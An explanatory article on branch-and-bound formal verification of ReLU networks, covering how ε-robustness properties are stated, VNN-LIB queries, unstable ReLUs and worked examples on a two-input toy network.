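# Formal verification of ReLU networks by branch-and-bound: stating ε-robustness properties and finding the largest verified radius

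## ReLU networks and the question a verifier answers

Formal verification of a neural network means proving a statement about its behaviour on every input in some set, including the infinitely many that testing cannot reach. Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that no small change to a correctly classified input, such as a photograph, makes the label wrong. A verifier takes the network, the input and a limit ε on the size of the change, and tries either to prove that no change within the limit alters the label or to find one that does. Much of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. These networks are piecewise linear, so the question reduces to a finite, though often enormous, number of linear problems.

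### Feed-forward ReLU networks

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. This step is an affine map. A hidden layer then applies a nonlinear function to each result separately. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The input z is called the pre-activation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a whole layer as ReLU(WV + B), where V holds the values of the previous layer, W the weights and B the biases. W and B are set during training and stay constant during verification, which comes afterwards.

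The last layer of a classifier normally omits the ReLU and yields one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so the answer is right if every margin is positive. Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that a verifier can treat convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, as linear nodes whose connections share some weights.

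A ReLU has two linear pieces. When its pre-activation z is at least 0, it is active and outputs z; when z is at most 0, it is inactive and outputs 0. If we fix which piece applies to every ReLU in the network, each layer becomes an affine map, so the whole network is affine too. The inputs consistent with that choice satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, so they form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into polyhedra and is affine on each. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines piecewise-linear networks this way. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, preserves this property, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh do not.

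### The example network

A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work by hand and serves as the example throughout:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- score of class A = 1.2
- score of class B = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The output layer gives A weight 0 on both ReLUs and a bias of 1.2, so A's score is always 1.2. The margin of A over B is 1.2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). The reference input, around which we ask about robustness, is (0, 0). Both pre-activations are 0 there, and the network classifies the input as A with a margin of 1.2.

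| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | Score of B | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | A |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.3 | B |
| (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A |
| (−0.75, 0) | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.2 | A |

Raising x1 to 0.75 is enough to change the answer. Lowering it by the same amount has no effect because both ReLUs are then inactive.

Each of the two ReLUs can be active or inactive, and all four combinations occur here. Where x1 ≥ |x2|, both ReLUs are active and the margin is 1.2 − 2x1. Where x2 ≥ |x1|, only the first is active and the margin is 1.2 − x1 − x2. Where −x2 ≥ |x1|, only the second is active and the margin is 1.2 − x1 + x2. In the remaining quarter of the plane, where x1 ≤ −|x2|, neither is active and the margin is 1.2. The formulas agree along the diagonals where the regions meet, so the margin is continuous, but its gradient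 changes there.

### Adversarial examples and failed attacks

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's prediction arbitrarily. The altered images also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause is that such networks are close to linear, rather than the nonlinearity and overfitting proposed earlier. For example, in a sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of 1 or −1, moving every input by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction moves the sum by 10.

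Theoretical results also describe how near the closest adversarial example lies, at least for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reviews such results for fully connected ReLU networks. For an input x with d coordinates, a change of Euclidean length around ‖x‖/√d is typically enough to produce an adversarial example, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 coordinates, that is on the order of a hundredth of the input's length. The paper's own theorem extends the finding to convolutional networks and shows that a single gradient step reaches such a point with probability at least 0.95, but it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. These results don't settle the question for a particular trained network and input, as a verifier must.

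Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack for finding adversarial examples. It starts at a random point of the ε-ball, the set of inputs in which no coordinate differs from the reference input by more than ε. It then moves step by step in the direction that lowers the margin, returning to the ball whenever a step leads outside. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust on this ball, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that point.

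A failed attack doesn't show whether the property holds. Suppose an attack on the example network with ε = 0.75 starts at (−0.3, 0.1). The pre-activations are −0.2 and −0.4, so both ReLUs are inactive and the margin is flat in every direction. The attack therefore ends where it began, although the ball contains the counterexample (0.75, 0). The flat region covers a quarter of the ball. A few restarts would solve the problem here, since from each of the other three regions the margin slopes down to −0.3 at the edge of the ball.

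Restarts do not always help. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near their reference inputs and to resist attack everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, along with AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks. All of these attacks missed 206 of the planted counterexamples, in networks that take between 10 and 75 numbers as input. On the two networks they measured, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. The planted points are thus very close to the edge of a correctly classified region, which makes them easy to miss. Because these networks are artificial, the experiment does not show how often a strong attack misses a counterexample in an ordinary network.

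The history of defences is better evidence on that point. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) notes that new attacks later defeated several training methods that had looked successful when published. Those methods had passed the earlier tests because the attacks used were weak.

### Three outcomes, and what they are worth

In a query, a verifier checks one property at one value of ε. The result is verified if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, refuted if it finds one, and undecided if it does neither within its time or memory limit. For the example network, (0.75, 0) refutes robustness at ε = 0.75.

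Many tools print the first two outcomes as UNSAT and SAT. The words come from logic solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Here the constraints describe a counterexample, so SAT (satisfiable) means that one exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention for the field's annual contest, which gives 10 points for a correct result of either kind, 0 for an undecided query and −150 for a wrong result.

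Katz and colleagues saw all three outcomes when they tested 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst advice in such a situation, held for one network and failed for 35.

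A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports a proof, no counterexample exists. Even a program that answers "undecided" to every query is sound. A verifier is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues explain the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers through the set of outputs that the network can produce from the ε-ball. A complete verifier reasons about exactly that set, while an incomplete one reasons about a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, neither does the true one, so the proof is valid. If the larger set does contain a wrong answer, the network may be unable to produce it from the ε-ball, so the query stays undecided.

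Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false, which includes attacks. Under the definition above, however, an attack is unsound only when someone treats its failure to find a counterexample as a proof. Bunel and colleagues also stress that verification must show that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one.

A complete verifier can determine exactly how many test inputs have adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues applied theirs to a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, allowing each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. An attack alone would have given only a lower bound on this percentage, and an incomplete verifier only an upper bound. A complete verifier may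 need a long time to answer, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method is fast in every case. Under a time limit, it also leaves queries open. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can still settle them if it runs longer.

### Origins of the field

Bunel and colleagues trace the idea to Zakrzewski, who proposed a method for networks with one hidden layer in 2001. For years afterwards, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes. In 2017 several groups developed methods that use the ReLU's two-piece shape. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, into Reluplex, which fixes a ReLU as active or inactive only after repeated attempts to correct its value fail. Reluplex handled networks with 300 ReLUs, but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes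 that one query could take hours. Ehlers built Planet, in which a solver for true-or-false formulas chooses the piece for each ReLU and linear programming rules out impossible choices. Others turned the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) gave each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1 and used a general-purpose solver to compute how large a disturbance a classifier tolerates. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) then showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch-and-bound, a scheme that keeps dividing a problem and discards every part that provably contains no counterexample. By combining the strengths of these methods, the team achieved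 a speed-up of almost two orders of magnitude. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 still use branch-and-bound, with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

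## Stating ε-robustness as a property to prove or refute

To verify robustness, we have to specify a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy for every input in the set. For local robustness, the set is the ε-ball around a reference input, and the condition is that the correct class keeps the highest score. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, points out that the ACAS Xu properties have a similar form, with a range of flight situations as the input set.

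### The input set

Defining robustness requires deciding what counts as a small change, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this means choosing a measure of distance. The ε-ball defined earlier uses the ℓ∞ norm, as most verification work does. This norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball contains every input x with |xi − x0i| ≤ ε for each coordinate i, where x0 is the reference input. With d coordinates, this gives 2d linear inequalities, which define a box. For the example network at ε = 0.5, the box is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

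Boxes are convenient because each coordinate varies independently, so we can minimise a linear function over a box by setting each coordinate to its lower limit if its weight is positive and to its upper limit if its weight is negative.

Three other measures are common:

| Norm | Size of a change | Ball in two dimensions | Size of the change (0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | square | 0.4 |
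| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | disc | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | diamond | 0.7 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed coordinates | cross, for a budget of 1 | 2 |

At the same radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. A proof of robustness over the ℓ∞ ball therefore covers the other two, but a counterexample in the ℓ∞ ball may lie outside them. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a corner of the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 is at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the reference image, well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1.

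*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the ℓ0 ball, in which an attacker may change up to ε pixels, where ε is now a whole number, and give each any valid value. Five pixels in a 28 × 28 image can be chosen in about 2.4 trillion ways. The ball is not convex. For example, when ε = 1, the midpoint between changes to two different pixels changes both, so it lies outside the ball. The smallest box around the ball is the entire input domain, because any pixel may change. A verifier that replaced the ball with this box would have to prove the property for every possible image.

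*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) describes the smallest convex set containing the ℓ0 ball as the intersection of the ball's bounding box and a stretched version of the ℓ1 ball. Minimising a linear function over the ℓ0 ball itself is easy. If at most k pixels may change, the minimum is the function's value at the original image minus the sum of the k largest reductions achievable by changing single pixels.

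### Valid and normalised pixels

If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the box should be clipped to that range. The lower limit for a pixel with value x becomes max(0, x − ε) and the upper limit min(1, x + ε). At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel with value 0.02 can range from 0 to about 0.051. Without clipping, a proof still covers all the valid images, because the unclipped box contains them, but a counterexample may include pixel values below 0 or above 1.

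The fraction 8/255 comes from images that store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and it lets each pixel change by up to eight steps. The box also contains all the values between steps. A counterexample may therefore need rounding to be saved as an ordinary image file, and the network may classify the rounded image correctly.

Many networks do not take pixel values directly. A preprocessing step first subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, which changes the scale on which ε has its meaning. Take a pixel at step 128, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25:

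- On the scale from 0 to 1, its value is 128/255 ≈ 0.502. With ε = 8/255 it can range from 120/255 ≈ 0.471 to 136/255 ≈ 0.533.
- After normalisation, the range runs from (0.471 − 0.5)/0.25 ≈ −0.118 to (0.533 − 0.5)/0.25 ≈ 0.133.
- The distance from the middle of this range to either end is (8/255)/0.25 = 32/255 ≈ 0.125.

If someone applies 8/255 to the normalised value instead, the pixel can move by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255, or two brightness steps. Both results would be labelled ε = 8/255, although one covers a pixel change four times as large as the other. Normalisation of colour images often uses a different σ for each channel, so a single ε in pixel units becomes three different limits after normalisation. The simplest precaution is to make normalisation the network's first affine layer, which keeps ε in pixel units.

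### The output condition and its negation

Let B be the ε-ball, y the correct class and fj(x) the score of class j. The network is robust on B if

fy(x) − fj(x) > 0 for every x in B and every rival class j ≠ y.

With ten classes, the property joins nine conditions with "and", each requiring one margin to be positive. Deng and colleagues write the same property as a single inequality, as does *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The inequality requires the minimum margin, over all rivals and all inputs in the ball, to be greater than 0. The minimum exists because the margin is continuous and the ball includes its boundary.

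Solvers search for counterexamples, so they receive the negation. "For every input" becomes "for some input", "and" becomes "or", and "greater than" becomes "at most":

for some x in B, fy(x) ≤ f1(x) or fy(x) ≤ f2(x) or …, with one term for each rival.

The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe require robustness to be stated in this form. Joining the terms with "and" instead of "or" is an easy mistake. A counterexample would then have to make every rival class score at least as high as the correct class at once. Few inputs do that, so a solver would return UNSAT for many networks that are not robust.

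A verifier can also check each rival class separately, which means nine smaller searches when there are ten classes. A counterexample in any of them refutes the property, but verifying it requires a proof for all nine.

### The margin as a last linear layer

The last layer of a classifier computes scores Wh + b, where h holds the outputs of the final hidden layer. Subtracting one score from another is also a linear operation, so it can merge with this layer. For the correct class y and a rival j, the margin is

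(wy − wj) · h + (by − bj),

where wy and wj are the rows of W for the two classes. In the example network, A has weights (0, 0) and bias 1.2, and B has weights (1, 1) and bias 0. The merged layer has weights (−1, −1) and bias 1.2, which gives the margin 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). The query is now whether the minimum of this one output over the ball is positive.

Merging the layers makes bounds tighter. Suppose class A scores h + 1 and class B scores h, where h can be anything from 0 to 5. If a verifier bounds the two scores separately, A's score is at least 1 and B's is at most 5, so it can only guarantee that A's margin over B is at least −4. If it subtracts first, h cancels and the margin is exactly 1. Deng and colleagues compute their bounds directly on the margin for each rival. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a verifier can finish a proof without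 the exact minimum, since any lower bound above 0 means the correct class stays ahead on the whole ball.

Because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), a few additional ReLUs can also reduce nine margins to their minimum, which makes the property part of the network. Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition, similarly combines the network and the specification into a single model.

### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

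A verifier usually receives two files. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a trained model as a graph of operations with their weights. The other holds the property in VNN-LIB, a text format based on the language of general-purpose logic solvers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the two are kept separate so that the verifier can work on the same model file that the finished product will run, rather than on a translation of it.

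For the example network at ε = 0.5, the property looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[0]  0.5))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[1]  0.5))

(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Counting starts at 0, so X[0] is x1, Y[0] is the score of A and Y[1] is the score of B. Each operator comes before the two values it compares. The first four assertions describe the square, and the last one describes a wrong answer. SAT means some input satisfies all five. The formulas for the four regions of the example network give a lowest margin of 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2 on this square, so the correct result is UNSAT. With a third class, the last line would be `(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])))`.

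Version 1.0 had no network declaration. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues point out that it had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and that it covered only one network with one input and one output. They add that users couldn't specify whether a tool should calculate with exact real numbers or rounded floating-point numbers, and that the version never precisely defined the mathematical problem a query stood for.

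People worked around these limits by altering the networks. One competition benchmark checks whether a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its input. Version 1.0 could not express this, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the input to the output.

Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (14 December 2025) lists the changes in version 2.0, which include a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. The new version allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers. Each declaration includes a number type. With the type `real`, used above, a tool may treat the network as a function on real numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that rounding may make the result wrong for the network as it runs. The release also standardises the commands for starting a verifier and includes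 libraries for reading the files.

Benchmarks adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version. Some tools still fell back on the 1.0 files when the 2.0 files contained constructs they did not recognize. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute, so version 2.0 lists what such a definition must supply but does not provide one.

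### Ties, wrong answers and ambiguous images

At the input (0.6, 0), both classes of the example network score 1.2. Software that picks the highest score often breaks ties by taking the first class in the list, which here would be A, the correct answer. However, the condition "margin greater than 0" fails there, and the VNN-LIB query above counts the tie as a counterexample because it uses "at most". This affects the result at ε = 0.6, where the lowest margin on the ball is exactly 0, along the whole edge x1 = 0.6. With ties as counterexamples, the property is false at ε = 0.6, and 0.6 is the robust radius. If ties counted as correct, the property would hold at 0.6 and fail at every larger ε. Such ties are rare in practice, and rounding errors can make either class score higher.

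A second difficulty is that definitions differ when the network misclassifies the reference input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compares the network's answer at every point in the ball with the true label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares it with the network's own answer at the reference input. Suppose the true class of (0, 0) in the example were B. Under the first definition, the reference input is itself a counterexample, so the property fails for every ε, including 0. Under the second, the network is robust at ε = 0.5, because it gives the same wrong answer throughout the square. Both definitions are useful, but a count of "robust" inputs means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

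Stability alone is not enough, because a network that always gives the same answer is stable. If we set B's output weights in the example to 0, the margin is 1.2 everywhere and the network classifies every input as A. It is robust at every reference input and every ε by the second definition, but only at inputs that really belong to A by the first. On a test set with ten equally common classes, that would be 10% of the inputs.

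Both definitions also assume that one label is right for the whole ball. If the true label changes within the ball, a classifier that gets every input right cannot be robust there. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, 2025) examined how often this affects reported counterexamples. They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Some counterexamples were digits that a person could reasonably read as the network did, such as a 0 that also resembled a 6.

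The team could not inspect thousands of images by hand, so they used a group of other classifiers to test whether a label was reasonable. A label passed if about 30% of the classifiers chose it. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples had labels that passed. The researchers then looked at all 695 themselves, rejected 13 of the 48, and added 44 others whose labels they found reasonable. That makes 79, or 11.4%, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the same procedure gave 35 of 615, or 5.7%. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, even on handwritten digits, where ambiguity is common.

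As a remedy, Afzal and colleagues propose accepting any label that the judges consider reasonable for the reference image. If they consider both 1 and 7 reasonable, the network may output either one anywhere in the ball, and only a different label counts as a violation. For the same MNIST network, α,β-CROWN found 682 counterexamples under this rule, and the researchers excused only 22 of them after inspection. The number of verified images rose from 294 to 307. This guarantee is weaker, because the network may now switch between 1 and 7 even on an image that is clearly a 7. The result also depends on the judges, who missed more than half of the excusable cases in the first hand check.

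### Global robustness and robust accuracy

A local property concerns one reference input. A global property requiring that no change of size ε alters the answer at any input would hold only for a network with a constant answer, because every classifier with two possible answers and continuous scores has nearby inputs with different answers. In the example, (0.59, 0) gives A and (0.61, 0) gives B.

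*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a definition with a second tolerance, δ. If two inputs in a given region differ by at most ε in each coordinate, a chosen output must differ by at most δ. This suits a cruise controller, whose commands should not jump when its surroundings barely change. In the example network, B's score changes at most twice as fast as the inputs, so a change of 0.1 in each input changes the score by at most 0.2.

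Local robustness leaves only the changed input unknown, whereas global robustness fixes neither input, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB supports this by letting a query declare a second copy of the same network, and the verifier can use results about one copy when analyzing the other.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no change within a fixed ε produces a wrong answer. It covers more than robustness at one input but less than robustness at all inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that a developer usually cares about every relevant input rather than a single one. The usual substitute for checking all of them is to check the ε-balls around the test inputs.

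Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks whose training aimed to make them provably robust. The tests used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 10,000 images per network. For three of these networks, all with the same type of architecture, the results were:

| Data set and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
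| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |

The upper end of each range assumes that every undecided image is robust. The two CIFAR-10 rows use different networks, and ordinary accuracy falls from 83.54% to 57.19% partly because the less accurate network was trained for a larger ball. Interpreting a robust accuracy therefore requires knowing its ε, data set and norm.

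Each proof covers every point in the ball around its own image, but not the balls around new images. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that the data distribution is accessible only through a finite test set. Extending the percentage to future images therefore gives a statistical estimate. For a share of 66% among 10,000 randomly drawn images, the standard error is about half a percentage point, provided that future images come from the same source.

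### Whether the ball captures what matters

Critics object that real changes to an image rarely resemble those in an ε-ball. Brightening a photograph by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves its content obvious but takes it far outside a ball of radius 8/255. Moving the camera slightly can change pixels along an edge from black to white. Most images inside the ball have a separate tiny change in every pixel, in patterns that no camera is likely to produce. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still misclassify photographs taken in fog, or violate it because of inputs it will never receive.

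Small independent changes do occur, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites sensor noise and uncleaned data as examples. An adversary can also choose a pattern that would not occur naturally, and a proof for the ball covers every pattern within it, so nobody has to predict the adversary's choice. These are good reasons to verify ε-balls where noise or tampering is the concern, but they do not answer the objection about brightness or camera movement.

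The better answer to that point is to change the input set and keep the rest of the method. To model brightening, we can put an affine layer in front of the network that adds the same amount t to every pixel. The verifier then searches over the single number t, and its range can be much wider than 8/255. Several benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues take a similar approach:

- MetaRoom covers small camera movements in indoor scenes. Its designers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and use these as the sides of a box.
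- The distribution-shift benchmark puts an image generator in front of a digit classifier. The generator has learned to slant digits, and the verifier searches over the generator's internal settings.
- safeNLP concerns sentences. Its designers reword a sentence in several ways, convert each version into 30 numbers and take the smallest box that contains them all.

These sets are closer to real changes, but each has a limitation. MetaRoom's boxes also contain images that no camera position would give, and its movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about slanted digits depends on how accurately the generator models slanting. The boxes in safeNLP may leave out rewordings that nobody tried.

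*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports the same problem for a time-series classifier subject to random noise, missing data and gradual drift. A processing step turns each series into a histogram before the network receives it, and the researchers could not compute exactly which histograms these changes might produce. For the random changes, they altered each series ten times, drew an envelope around the ten histograms and gave it to Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks. Marabou found a histogram inside one envelope that the network misclassified, but that histogram may not come from any real series. A proof for an envelope would not cover every random change either, because an eleventh could produce a histogram outside it.

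## Unstable ReLUs and why exact verification is hard

Exact verification is hard because some ReLUs can switch between their linear pieces inside the ε-ball. If every ReLU stayed on one linear piece throughout the ball, the network would be affine there, and a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, would give the exact minimum margin.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

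Suppose a verifier has proved that a ReLU's pre-activation z lies between l and u for every input in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is stably active and outputs z everywhere in the ball.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stably inactive and outputs 0 everywhere in the ball.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and either piece may apply.

A verifier can replace a stable ReLU with the linear function z or 0 and lose nothing.

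For a neuron in the first hidden layer, we can calculate exactly when the ReLU becomes unstable. Its pre-activation is z = w1x1 + … + wdxd + b, with value z0 at the reference input. Changing coordinate i by at most ε changes z by at most ε|wi|. The coordinates vary independently, so all these changes can push z in the same direction at once. With S = |w1| + … + |wd|, the exact bounds are therefore

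l = z0 − εS and u = z0 + εS.

The condition l < 0 means z0 < εS, and u > 0 means −z0 < εS, so the ReLU is unstable exactly when |z0| < εS.

Take a neuron with weights (1, 2) and z0 = 0.9, so that S = 3:

| ε | l | u | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | stably active |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | stably active |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 2.1 | unstable |

The ReLU becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.9/3 = 0.3. This threshold, |z0|/S, is the ℓ∞ distance from the reference input to the nearest point where z = 0. In the example network, both pre-activations are 0 at the reference input, so both ReLUs are unstable for every ε above 0. At ε = 0.5, each has bounds l = −1 and u = 1.

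Each first-layer ReLU becomes unstable at its own threshold value of ε and stays unstable for every larger ε. Deeper layers have no such simple formula, because their pre-activations depend on earlier ReLUs. However, a larger ball contains the smaller one, so the true range of every pre-activation never shrinks as ε grows. A larger ε therefore leaves the verifier with more unstable ReLUs. Because a query's difficulty depends on ε as well as on the network's size, Bunel and colleagues tested verifiers on the same network at a range of ε values. Queries can become easier again when the ball is large enough to contain counterexamples that an attack finds quickly.

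In deeper layers, whether a ReLU is labelled unstable also depends on how tight the bounds are. Suppose we feed the example network's margin, 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), into a further ReLU. At ε = 0.5, each of the two existing ReLUs outputs between 0 and 1. Treating them as independent gives l = 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the new ReLU is labelled unstable. But the two cannot both output 1 at the same input, and the margin never falls below 0.2, so the new ReLU is always active. The next section describes better methods of computing l and u, which can show that such ReLUs are stable.

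Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in digit classifiers at ε = 0.1. In a network with 48,064 ReLUs, trained to be provably robust, an average of only 312 per image were possibly unstable. They also compared two networks that shared an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs may not explain the whole difference in time, because the verifier could also rule out more rival classes in advance for the faster network.

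### Activation patterns

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Within a given ball, the states of stable ReLUs are already fixed, so we only need to choose states for the unstable ones. Each choice adds linear conditions on the pre-activation z and the output y: z ≥ 0 and y = z for an active ReLU, z ≤ 0 and y = 0 for an inactive one. Once we have fixed the state of every unstable ReLU, only linear conditions remain, so minimising the margin is a linear program. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the same reduction for networks with no ReLUs.

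For the example network at ε = 0.5, the pattern "first ReLU active, second inactive" gives this program:

minimise 1.2 − x1 − x2
subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, −0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5.

The minimum is 0.2, at (0.5, 0.5). The opposite pattern and the pattern with both ReLUs active also give 0.2, and the pattern with neither active gives 1.2. Every input in the ball belongs to at least one of these patterns, so the four results together prove robustness at ε = 0.5. If one of the programs had returned a margin of 0 or less, its solution would have been a counterexample.

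With k unstable ReLUs, there are 2^k activation patterns, and in the worst case a verifier must solve a linear program for each. That is a manageable 1,024 programs for k = 10, but about 2.7 × 10^36 for k = 121. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that proving one more ReLU stable halves this worst-case count.

Many of these patterns cannot occur, because the inequalities they impose have no common solution in the ball. Suppose we subtract 0.8 from both pre-activations of the example network:

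- z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.8
- z2 = x1 − x2 − 0.8

At ε = 0.5, z1 and z2 each range from −1.8 to 0.2, so both ReLUs are unstable. Both can be active only if z1 + z2 = 2x1 − 1.6 is at least 0, which requires x1 ≥ 0.8. No input in the ball satisfies this, so only three of the four activation patterns are possible.

The number of inputs also limits the number of patterns. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes state along a straight line, and k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions. A hundred ReLUs thus produce at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 ≈ 10^30 combinations of states. For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound that grows as n^(hd), where n is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, h the number of hidden layers and d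 the number of inputs.

Typical networks have far fewer regions than this bound allows. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a randomly initialised network of any depth has, on average, at most as many patterns as its number of neurons raised to the power d, the number of inputs. In their experiments, this limit also described networks well during training. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, it is about 2.4 × 10^12 patterns, compared with 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 combinations.

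For an image with 784 pixels, however, 300^784 is far larger than 2^300, so the bound rules out nothing. The possible patterns are also unknown in advance. Branch-and-bound, covered in a later section, fixes a few ReLUs at a time and can discard many patterns at once.

### The mixed-integer encoding

The mixed-integer programs mentioned earlier avoid listing patterns by giving each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with pre-activation z, output y and bounds l and u, Tjeng and colleagues use these constraints:

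- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a

Substituting the two values of a shows that the encoding is exact.

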